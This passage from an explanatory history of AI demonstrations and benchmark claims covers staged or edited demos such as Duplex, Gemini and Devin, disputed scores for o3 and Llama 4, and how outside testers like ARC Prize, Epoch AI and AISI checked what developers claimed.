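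In December 2017 Goertzel's new company, SingularityNET, sold digital tokens for an online marketplace where AI programs would trade services. It raised about $36 million in roughly a minute, more than the $25 million he had once sought to finish OpenCog. Sophia featured prominently in the publicity, but projects without a robot raised similar sums at the height of that cryptocurrency boom, so nobody can say how much of the money was due to Sophia. The tokens lost most of their value during 2018, as most cryptocurrencies did.

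### Human operators and film editors

In May 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of a program called Duplex calling a hair salon and a restaurant. The program said "um" and "mm-hmm", and the people who answered did not seem to realise they were talking to a machine. The news site Axios noticed that neither business gave its name when it picked up and that there was little background noise. Google would not say whether it had edited the recordings.

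Google had described the system's limits that same day in a technical post. Duplex could handle only a few kinds of call, such as bookings and questions about opening hours, and it could pass a call to a human operator when it got stuck. In June the company let journalists answer live calls in restaurants, which was stronger evidence than the recordings because the journalists could ask awkward questions. The New York Times reported in May 2019 that people made most of the successful bookings in its own trial. Google told the paper that a human placed about 25% of calls from the start and stepped in on about 15% of the rest. By those figures the machine handled about 64% of calls alone (0.75 × 0.85), which still made it a useful service. Google disclosed its operators when asked, unlike some founders whom prosecutors later charged over hidden human labour.

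Google's film of its Gemini model, released on 6 December 2023, relied on editing. A person draws, makes hand gestures and moves objects around a table while a voice comments immediately, as if the model were watching live video. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reported the next day that Google had given the model still images and typed prompts. Some prompts gave the model more help than the film revealed. In one scene, a hand silently makes the shapes for rock, paper and scissors, and the voice recognises the game. The prompt had supplied all three pictures together, with a hint that it was a game.

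Google had published these prompts in a blog post for developers, and it disclosed in a note under the film that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers. The model did produce the answers, but the film misrepresented how much a person had to prepare and whether the model could follow events as they happened. Following events live was the new ability that most impressed viewers. Alphabet's shares rose about 5% on 7 December, before most investors could have read how Google had made the film.

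Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots poured drinks and chatted with guests at a company event near Los Angeles in October 2024. Musk told the crowd that Optimus would be able to babysit children and mow the lawn. It soon emerged that people were controlling many of the robots' actions remotely. One operator, speaking through a robot, admitted to human help when a guest asked. The event still demonstrated hardware that could balance and grip a cup, but it gave almost no evidence about whether software could control the robots without human help, as Musk's forecast required.

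### Devin

The startup Cognition announced Devin on 12 March 2024 as the first AI software engineer. Devin was an agent, a program built around a language model that can take many steps by itself, and it could use a command line, a code editor and a web browser. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) presented short films of Devin building a website, fixing bugs and doing a job from Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. Cognition also announced that Devin "has even completed real jobs on Upwork" (quoted in Outlook Business, *Cognition AI launches Devin, world's first AI software engineer*). Most people who wanted to check this had to join a waiting list.

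The launch also included a score on SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 problems that users or developers had reported in open-source Python projects. A system solves a problem if its changes to the code pass the tests that came with the real fix. Devin solved 13.86%, compared with 1.96% for the best earlier system that had to find the right files itself and 4.80% for the best one that was told which files to edit.

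Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), published three days later, explained how the company had obtained the score. Devin had solved 79 of 570 randomly chosen problems. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 17%, so luck cannot explain the lead, but the harness can explain part of it. Devin had up to 45 minutes to run code, read the errors and try again, whereas the earlier models had to produce a fix without running anything. Cognition acknowledged that the results were not strictly comparable. It also acknowledged that Devin's underlying models had probably seen the projects' code in training, but noted that the same applied to the earlier models. The Decoder's *Cognition unveils AI-powered software developer Devin for better programming* noted that the comparison left out newer models such as Claude 3 and that Cognition had not disclosed which models Devin used.

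Cognition published Devin's code changes, so anyone could rerun the tests on them. In April, researchers at Princeton released an open-source agent that solved about 12% of the benchmark, which made Devin's score more believable but also less exceptional.

The Upwork film held up much worse. A programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs went through it frame by frame in April 2024. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* summarises what he and others found:

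- The client wanted to use an existing program for detecting road damage, and asked for detailed instructions for running it on an Amazon cloud server. Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the request, which left that part out, and Devin produced a different piece of work.
- The film appears to show Devin finding an error in the client's code. The error was in a file that Devin had created.
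- Devin took many hours. The critic did what the client had asked in about 30 minutes.
- The words "road damage" were visible in the search box, which suggests that Cognition had looked for a suitable job.

Choosing a favourable example is normal in advertising, but the claim that Devin had completed a real job is harder to excuse, because the film showed no delivery to the client and no payment. In Internet of Bugs' *Updates*, the critic recalled being surprised that Devin had made the bugs itself, having thought it perfectly reasonable that a language model could debug real code. All of this was visible in the footage or the public job posting, without access to Devin.

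Cognition began selling Devin to the public in December 2024, and customers could then choose the tasks. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) describes a trial at the research company Answer.AI. Of 20 tasks, Devin succeeded at 3 and failed at 14, and 3 were inconclusive. Its first job, copying data from one online service to another, went very well. Later it spent more than a day trying to set up several applications in a way that the hosting service did not support, and it invented features that did not exist. One tester spent several hours on Devin's attempts at a feature before giving up and writing it in 90 minutes. The team mainly complained that they could not predict which tasks would work, so they had to check everything.

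Twenty tasks is a small sample, and the testers judged the results themselves. At least three of the failures involved nbdev, an unusual programming tool from their own circle, which probably made Devin look worse than it would have elsewhere. But the testers were also lenient, and counted a set of research notes as a success although some of the code in it was wrong. *Testing Devin* (2024) reports that in a trial by an engineer at Liquid AI, Devin fully completed one of ten tasks, the simplest, at a total cost of $212. Across the two trials, Devin fully completed 4 of 30 tasks, or 13%. This is close to Cognition's 13.86%, though partly by coincidence, since the tasks were different. Still, a customer who relied on the benchmark score instead of the films would have had about the right expectations.

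The critique had little visible effect on Cognition's funding. The company had raised $21 million by the launch. Within weeks of the frame-by-frame video, the press reported a new $175 million investment at a valuation of about $2 billion.

### Which abilities became ordinary

Defenders of these demonstrations argue that they show where the technology is heading, and that people who wait for a finished product will be late to understand what is coming. Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of Gemini, said the 2023 film illustrated what people could build with the model and was made to inspire developers. Developments since then make the defenders' argument a serious one.

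| Demonstration | Ability that viewers thought they saw | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Vicarious, 2013 | Reading distorted text | Google reported 99.8% on its hardest text CAPTCHAs in 2014 |
| Sophia, 2017 | Open-ended conversation | Ordinary after the release of ChatGPT in 2022 |
| Duplex, 2018 | Telephoning businesses | Google offered AI calls to local businesses through its search engine in 2025 |
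| Gemini film, 2023 | Talking about live video | Available in phone apps from OpenAI and Google by spring 2025 |
| Optimus, 2024 | Serving and household work | Musk told investors in January 2026 that the robot was still in research and development |
| Devin, 2024 | Doing a programmer's routine tasks | Large companies were using it widely by 2026 |

Five of the six abilities arrived, some within two years, so sceptics who took a misleading film as a sign that the ability was far away were usually wrong. But these demonstrations are famous, and famous ones may have a better record than the rest. The ability also did not always come from the project that had advertised it. Fluent conversation came from large language models, which did not draw on Sophia's scripts or OpenCog. Someone who bought SingularityNET's tokens after watching Sophia could have been right that the field would progress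 but wrong about which design would succeed.

The argument from direction also supports a forecast, but most of these makers were making claims about the present. Google could have captioned the Gemini film as showing a future product, and the film would have indicated the same direction. In May 2024 Google presented a similar assistant, Project Astra, in footage that it said it had shot in a single take and in real time, and that footage indicated the direction at least as well.

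Devin is the best case for the defenders. The Liquid AI engineer kept using it and by April 2025 considered it worth $500 a month. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), the engineer compared it to having three to five interns, although it still failed when a task became slightly more complex. Cognition's *Devin Annual Performance Review 2025* (2025) reported that the share of Devin's code changes that customers accepted had doubled in a year, though some of that increase may have come from customers learning which tasks to give it. Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (2026) stated that Devin committed 89% of the code Cognition's own engineers produced, but that figure doesn't show how much the engineers directed and checked the work.

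In December 2026 Cognition (2026) announced a valuation of $78 billion and annualized revenue of over $1.4 billion, including revenue from Windsurf, a code editor business it bought in 2025. Customers such as Citi, which has given Devin to 14,000 engineers, can see for themselves whether it works. The early investors did very well without knowing that. The first paying customers had seen the same films, and Devin failed at most of what they asked it to do.

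## 2024 to 2025: benchmark scores as launch claims, and how outsiders checked them

Cognition launched Devin with films and a benchmark score, and the score turned out to be a better guide to its abilities than the films. By the end of 2024 the large AI companies were relying mainly on scores to support their launch claims. On 20 December OpenAI introduced o3, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, in a live stream with many bar charts. The programmer Simon Willison, blogging as he watched, noted scores of 96.7% on a mathematics competition and 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions. The public could not use o3 yet, although OpenAI invited researchers to help test its safety.

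A benchmark score is harder to stage than a filmed demonstration, because someone else has usually written the questions. But the company still chooses how much computing to use, which version of the model to test and which results to publish, and a bar chart shows none of these choices. Outsiders eventually learned how much these choices had mattered for o3, because two organisations tested the version that customers received.

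### Two scores on ARC-AGI

The most surprising result was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that the researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to measure how well a system copes with problems unlike those it has seen before. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy, but language models' scores had risen only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024.

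The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, ran o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times as much computing.

People had solved such puzzles for the foundation at about $5 each. The exact cost of o3 was unknown because OpenAI had not set a price. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a paper introducing the next version of the benchmark, estimated $200 per puzzle for the lower score and $20,000 for the higher. The foundation's later estimates, based on the price of another model, are $26 and $4,560. The foundation's public leaderboard allowed $10,000 per run. At $200 per puzzle, even the lower-scoring run of 100 puzzles would have cost $20,000, too much to qualify, while at $26 it would have cost $2,600, within the limit.

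This was a real test because the foundation chose the puzzles and kept them hidden. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but wrote that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. By his criterion, AGI will exist when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the published training puzzles, which the rules allowed, but nobody had measured how much this helped its score. A combination of entries to the foundation's contest had reached 81% on another hidden set of puzzles with little computing power. Those entries were programs built for ARC puzzles, so a high score did not require general ability.

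OpenAI released o3 to customers in April 2025, and the foundation tested it again. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released model scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model from the one tested in December, and that customers could not get as much computing per question as the December model had used.

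The released model often failed to return an answer on its highest setting. It answered 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. Reporting 82% as its score would have been misleading, because the model tended to finish the easier puzzles first. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give about 30%. The foundation left the run off its leaderboard.

The December 2024 scores were therefore a poor guide to the released o3, though they better indicated what later models would do. The released o3 scored under 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. By December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) had verified a score of 37.6% on the same test for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 a puzzle.

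### Who owned the mathematics problems

OpenAI also reported o3's score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. In OpenAI's chart, reproduced by The Decoder, o3 scored 25.2% and the best earlier model scored 2.0%. According to BusinessGhana, Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said in the stream that o3 had needed "aggressive test-time compute settings" to get over 25%.

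Many people believed that Epoch kept the problems from all AI companies. On the day of the launch, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of its paper. In January 2025 a contractor complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that mathematicians had written problems without knowing who was paying. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. He said Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding until around the time of the launch, according to Fortune (2025).

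Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* stated that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had the solutions to all except a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that the institute could not vouch for o3's 25% score until it had tested the model on problems the model had not been exposed to, though he personally believed the score was genuine.

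OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the FrontierMath problems. Commenters on the LessWrong post replied that outsiders could not check this, and that a company can benefit from a benchmark without training on it. A company that can run the test whenever it likes can keep the changes that raise its score, much as Baidu had done with ImageNet. OpenAI's rivals did not have this access, so they could not prepare in the same way.

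Epoch tested the released o3 in April and got about 10%. The gap is roughly four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be luck. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a better harness or more computing power, and that the two tests may have used different problem sets (180 problems for OpenAI and 290 for Epoch). Contamination could have contributed, but the gap can be explained without it. The released model also did much worse on ARC-AGI-1, where OpenAI had never had the answers to the hidden puzzles. OpenAI's published results from December had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, but Chen gave the larger one in the stream.

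| Benchmark | o3 preview, December 2024 | o3 as released, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, at two levels of computing | 75.7% and 87.5% | 41% and 53% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Not run; ARC Prize guessed it might be under 30% | 1.9% and 2.9% |
| FrontierMath | Over 25%, in OpenAI's own run | About 10%, in Epoch AI's run |

Keeping problems secret protects a test from contamination but makes its scores harder to interpret. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that if a new model's score jumped from 30% to 60%, the public could not tell whether the model reasoned more deeply or more of the problems had turned out to be unexpectedly simple.

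Secrecy also meant few people could find mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch announced errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Scores rose, but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The original benchmark was more reliable for comparing models than for measuring what share of such problems they could solve.

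Despite these disputes, the best check from this period did not find that companies routinely inflated their scores. Epoch AI tested one leading model from each of eight developers on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and compared its results with the scores the developers had reported. None of the differences was statistically significant. Six of the eight developers reported a higher score than Epoch found, but by at most 2.8 points, and chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable to developers about one time in seven. Epoch's margin of error was too large to rule out an exaggeration of a few points. The check also covered only one well-known benchmark, which any outsider could run.

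### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, so that

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 17 points about 52%.

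Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. Its announcement, which Willison (2025) quotes, advertised "an experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, with a score of 1417, which put it second on the leaderboard. The Maverick that people could download was a different model. Willison missed the word "experimental" and at first reported the ranking as Maverick's own in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then added a correction. He follows new models closely, so many other readers probably missed it too.

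LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes, which showed that the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. The rules did not specifically forbid this, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. LMArena ranked the downloadable Maverick around 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (2025).

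Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that Meta had had many more entries to choose from. LMArena let some companies enter unnamed models, see their scores and publish only the scores they liked. Singh and colleagues identified 27 such entries from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories, and inferred that only some developers knew about the option.

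To measure how much this could help, they secretly entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They then entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Each score in the first pair had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. With margins of that size, luck alone would put the best of 27 identical copies roughly 20 points above their true level on average. This cannot explain a fall from 2nd place to 32nd, so most of Maverick's advantage probably came from tuning it to voters' tastes.

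Companies could tune their models in this way partly because LMArena gave them data. Google's models and OpenAI's models each received about a fifth of all the requests visitors typed. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks.

Many of the paper's contributors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of these was getting few votes. They disclosed this, and LMArena's statement about Maverick supports part of their case. Private testing also has a legitimate use, since a developer with several candidate models has to choose one somehow. The score becomes misleading when the developer uses the same votes to pick the winner and to advertise it. Singh and colleagues wanted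 LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to, say, three private entries at a time.

### Claims that outsiders corrected

Matt Shumer, who ran the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B on 5 September 2024 as the world's top open-source model. He had adapted it from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and released it for anyone to download, so others could check his scores immediately. The Decoder (2024) reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, found that it did worse than Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer replied that the uploaded files were a mixture of several models, and gave selected people access to a version on a private server.

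A month later Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, published the files, the data and the testing code. VentureBeat (2024) reports that he had found a bug in the original test. The score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 79.7% to 70.8%, while the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark, rose slightly. These results were still good, but they did not establish which model had been running in September. Users had noticed that the online version sometimes called itself Claude, Anthropic's model, and suspected that it was forwarding their questions to Claude. Chaudhary denied this, but critics pointed out that he had had a month to train a new model that behaved the same way.

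The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues more than a thousand problems left by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. In October 2025 Mark Sellke of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, then wrote that it had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" ones. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports. On his site "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing solutions in published papers. Weil deleted the post.

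Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet. This undervalues the search, because Bloom, who knows these problems as well as anyone, had missed the papers it found. But Weil had claimed that the model could invent proofs, which is a very different ability from finding them in the literature.

The same mistake was easy to make in good faith. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who worked with his friend Liam Price, announced on Bloom's site that a language model had solved problem 333 by itself. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). By 4 January 2026, within three months of Weil's false claim, Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve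 problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures.

On 1 September 2026, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark to measure how often models succeed, which a single correct proof cannot show. Bloom chose 68 open problems that he considered difficult and important. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300, and must produce a computer-checkable proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the four other models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets raised Astra's total to five, at a cost of over $220,000 across all attempts. Epoch reported these later results separately and left the official score at 3%.

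Prothean Systems, a small company looking for investors, announced in 2025 that it had gone beyond AGI to "emergent general intelligence". As evidence, it claimed to have solved all 400 tasks of ARC-AGI-2 in 0.887 seconds. Kyle Kingsbury, a software engineer known for testing databases, showed on his blog aphyr that this was impossible, because ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 training tasks and 120 public evaluation tasks, not 400. Prothean's instructions for verifying the result pointed to a file that did not exist, and the company had not published the code researchers were supposed to examine.

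Kingsbury then read the code of the online demonstration. The company advertised it as running entirely on the user's device, but it sent queries to Wikipedia and to an outside database. One feature supposedly measured how close two concepts were in meaning. It counted the letters in the two words, kept the last digit of the total and divided by ten, so "love" and "hate" would score 0.8 while "cat" and "kitten" would score 0.9. Kingsbury suspected that a chatbot had written much of the material, and warned that chatbots can convince people they have made a discovery. Prothean's makers may well have believed their claim.

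Kingsbury did not need access to the supposed system, because the claim contradicted the benchmark's public description. He could not have checked a claim to have gone beyond AGI this way if it had cited no benchmark.

### Two gold medals

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Each company's model wrote proofs in ordinary language for five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. OpenAI hired three former medallists to grade its model's proofs and announced the result on 19 July, the day of the closing ceremony. Google DeepMind waited until 21 July, after the Olympiad's own graders had marked its model's proofs.

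The organisers had reportedly asked AI companies to wait a week after the ceremony so that the students would get the attention first. OpenAI said it had been asked only to wait until the ceremony ended, and had done so. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said pointedly that his company had waited out of respect for the organisers' original request.

The choice of graders mattered because 35 was the minimum score for a gold medal. If OpenAI's graders had given one point too many, the correct result would have been silver. But both companies published their proofs, so other mathematicians could read them, and OpenAI's score stood. Official grading meant that people could trust Google's result on the day it appeared.

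Neither set of graders could judge how the models had produced the proofs. The Olympiad confirmed that Google's answers were correct but did not examine the system that produced them. The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on any self-reported competition result if the company had not disclosed its method beforehand. He pointed out that a human team would also do much better if its members had several days, could work together and submitted only their best attempts.

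### ARC Prize Verified

By late 2025 companies were quoting ARC-AGI scores at product launches and to raise early funding. They chose different puzzles and instructions for the models, so their scores were not comparable. To address this, the ARC Prize Foundation announced ARC Prize Verified in November. The programme would recognise only scores from the foundation's own runs on a hidden test set, and those with recognised scores could display a badge. Four professors, including Melanie Mitchell, would audit its methods.

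In the same announcement, ARC Prize welcomed donations from five AI laboratories to help build its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. This created a potential conflict of interest, because an organization that needs money from the laboratories it tests has a reason to please them. It could do so without changing any scores, for example by designing tasks that suit current models or by testing a donor's model sooner than a competitor's. The shared speech recognition tests of the 1980s did not have this problem, because the government paid for them and wanted to know which systems worked.

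The ARC Prize Foundation's *Official Testing Policy* bars donors from seeing hidden tasks or delaying results. It requires the foundation to name its donors publicly and to publish a new model's results within 30 days of the model's release. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a laboratory must stay out of decisions about it. These rules address what went wrong at FrontierMath, where the funder owned the problems, had most of the solutions and could keep its role secret.

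But they leave the foundation a lot of discretion. It chooses which models to test and normally accepts commercial ones only from companies with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, so a small startup with a remarkable system may not qualify. The panel, which now has three members, reviews the policy but not each result. A government grant or a levy on all developers would be a more independent source of money, but in 2025 no one was offering the foundation either on the scale it needed. Verification by a laboratory-funded nonprofit was still much better than the laboratories' own charts. Fortune (2026) found that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, one figure in its announcement for a rival's model fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day.

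Hidden puzzles have weaknesses that more funding would not fix. To test a company's model, the foundation usually has to send the puzzles through that company's servers. The foundation requires the company not to keep them but admits that some may leak. A model can also prepare for a hidden test without seeing it, if the published puzzles are similar enough. In 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta while working on a puzzle. ARC uses those colours, but the foundation had given the model only numbers and had not mentioned ARC. The foundation concluded that ARC puzzles were well represented in the model's training data, and that this was helping models by an unknown amount. Partly for this reason, it designed ARC-AGI-3 around unfamiliar interactive games.

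## 2018 to 2026: claims about systems that outsiders cannot use

ARC Prize and Epoch AI could check OpenAI's claims for o3 because they were eventually able to run the model that customers received. Other developers have asked people to believe in research or systems that they would not release, usually because they thought other people might use the work to do harm. These developers believed they had something impressive, whereas Goertzel and Wigmore had argued in 2011 that a half-built AGI would have nothing impressive to show.

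### MIRI stops publishing by default

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, announced that most of its research would now be "nondisclosed-by-default" (Soares, 2018, *2018 Update*). Results would stay inside the institute unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific gain in safety.

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, gave several reasons for not publishing its research. One was that research on making AI safe might also help people build more powerful AI, and nobody could tell in advance which results would do so. Soares compared two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the rounding errors in a calculation but never speeds it up, so its discoverer could safely publish it. But probability theory was central to developing programs that recognise images. If MIRI's ideas were more like probability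 theory, publishing them might bring dangerous systems closer.

Another reason was that MIRI's researchers avoided ideas they might later regret making public, and said they thought more freely in closed meetings. Soares also doubted that outsiders were missing much. He gave the example of Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which most scientists had no need to read because James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them into a few equations.

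Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, get useful criticism and raise money, since donors would have less to judge. According to MIRI (2018), the fundraiser that followed brought in $946,981 from 345 donors, passing its first target of $500,000 but missing its second of $1.2 million. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) lists three new research staff, including the well-known programmer Edward Kmett. So secrecy did not drive supporters away, but they could also judge MIRI by years of earlier papers. Supporters of a new group with the same policy would have had to rely on its word.

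In December 2020 MIRI told its supporters that its leaders now thought this research had largely failed. MIRI deserves credit for reporting a failure that nobody else could have discovered. But the policy had cut off one source of the feedback that Karnofsky found lacking in 2012.

### GPT-2 in four stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any piece of text for a page or more. OpenAI released a much smaller version and withheld the full model, explaining in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale.

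OpenAI disclosed that it had chosen the published samples by hand, that a good one took "a few tries", and that about half the attempts on familiar topics were reasonable. It labelled the best-known sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns, as having taken ten tries. A former OpenAI intern who had worked on similar systems wrote in KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) of being shocked by the unicorn story. In late 2016, the intern had searched for even one plausible sentence from an earlier model.

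In February OpenAI had no schedule for releasing the rest. In May it adopted what it called staged release, a plan to publish larger and larger versions and study the effects of each. A model's size here is its number of parameters, the values set during training.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | A list of possible misuses |
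| May | 355 million | 23% | Many other groups could already train a model this good |
| August | 774 million | 50% | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

Some researchers dismissed the exercise as a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The digital rights group EFF made the most specific criticisms. It objected that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before researchers could, and that headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed. It also said OpenAI had published a list of risks without rigorously assessing any of them. OpenAI had called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for telling a software maker about a flaw and waiting for a repair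 before going public. EFF argued that nobody could repair society's vulnerability to fake text, so it was unclear what OpenAI was waiting for.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that AI researchers would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research before anyone built AGI, and that somebody had to create the first ones. This defence does not depend on GPT-2 having been dangerous. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had released a similar model in stages, approved of the intention but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted". Vanya Cohen, who had recreated GPT-2, argued that withholding it did more to slow research on detecting fake text than to stop people copying it.

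The delay produced some measurements. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones from the New York Times. OpenAI noted that a person had picked the samples readers saw. This is sensible for studying propaganda, because a propagandist would also pick the best, but it makes the model's ordinary output look better than it was. By November, readers gave the full model 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the half-size model 6.72. OpenAI took this small difference as a reason to release the full version.

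The lack of observed misuse is hard to interpret. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, the delay may have helped prevent misuse, or people may have misused it without OpenAI noticing, a possibility the company acknowledged. Machine-written spam and fake news sites became common a few years later, but their makers used better models.

### What a refusal to release is worth as evidence

Outsiders cannot tell whether a withheld model is dangerous or its developer is exaggerating the danger. A developer could also withhold a model because a warning attracts attention, or because the model costs too much to run for the public.

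A developer's refusal to release a model is stronger evidence of danger when the developer would be unlikely to withhold a harmless one. For example, an observer might give a model a 10% chance of being seriously dangerous, and think its developer would withhold a dangerous model 90% of the time and a harmless one 45% of the time. The refusal is then twice as likely if the model is dangerous, a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the observer's belief to about 18%. If the developer would lose so much by withholding a model that it would hold back only 9% of harmless ones, the ratio would be 10 and the observer's belief would rise to about 53%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it matters what a company gives up by withholding a model. OpenAI had no product based on GPT-2 in February 2019, so it gave up little by withholding it.

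Sceptics cannot reasonably demand a public release as proof, because if the developer's warning is true, releasing the model would cause the harm the developer warned about. The developer can instead let a limited number of outsiders test the model. How convincing the tests are depends on who chooses the outsiders and what they are free to report.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it generally. Anthropic said that the model "demonstrates a leap" in finding weaknesses in software and working out how to exploit them. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their own software first. The programme included up to $100 million in free use of the model. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the programme as limited to a few major technology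 companies. Amazon's cloud business, Cloudflare, Mozilla and the security company Palo Alto Networks were among the organisations that reported results.

Anthropic's refusal was better evidence than OpenAI's had been in 2019, because Anthropic was giving up sales to everyone else, but it was also getting enormous publicity. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus collected reactions in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* One person he quotes complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and did not know what part people had played in its results, and suspected Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden". Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had helped spread the alarm with a video a few days after the announcement. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put himself at "50/50" on whether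 the claims had gone too far.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model. Its write-up, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, calls the model a step up from earlier ones in a field that was already improving fast, with the clearest gains on simulated multi-step attacks. But the simulated networks were weakly defended, and Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, emphasised that AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

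In June, Epoch AI compiled the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It assessed finding a flaw and exploiting one as separate abilities, and reached a different conclusion about each.

Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks of models' ability to exploit flaws into a single index. Scores had risen steadily since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the underlying scores came from Anthropic, but AISI's own tests also showed one of the largest jumps. According to Epoch, some sceptics had found the two models equal because they had seen results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or for benchmarks so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

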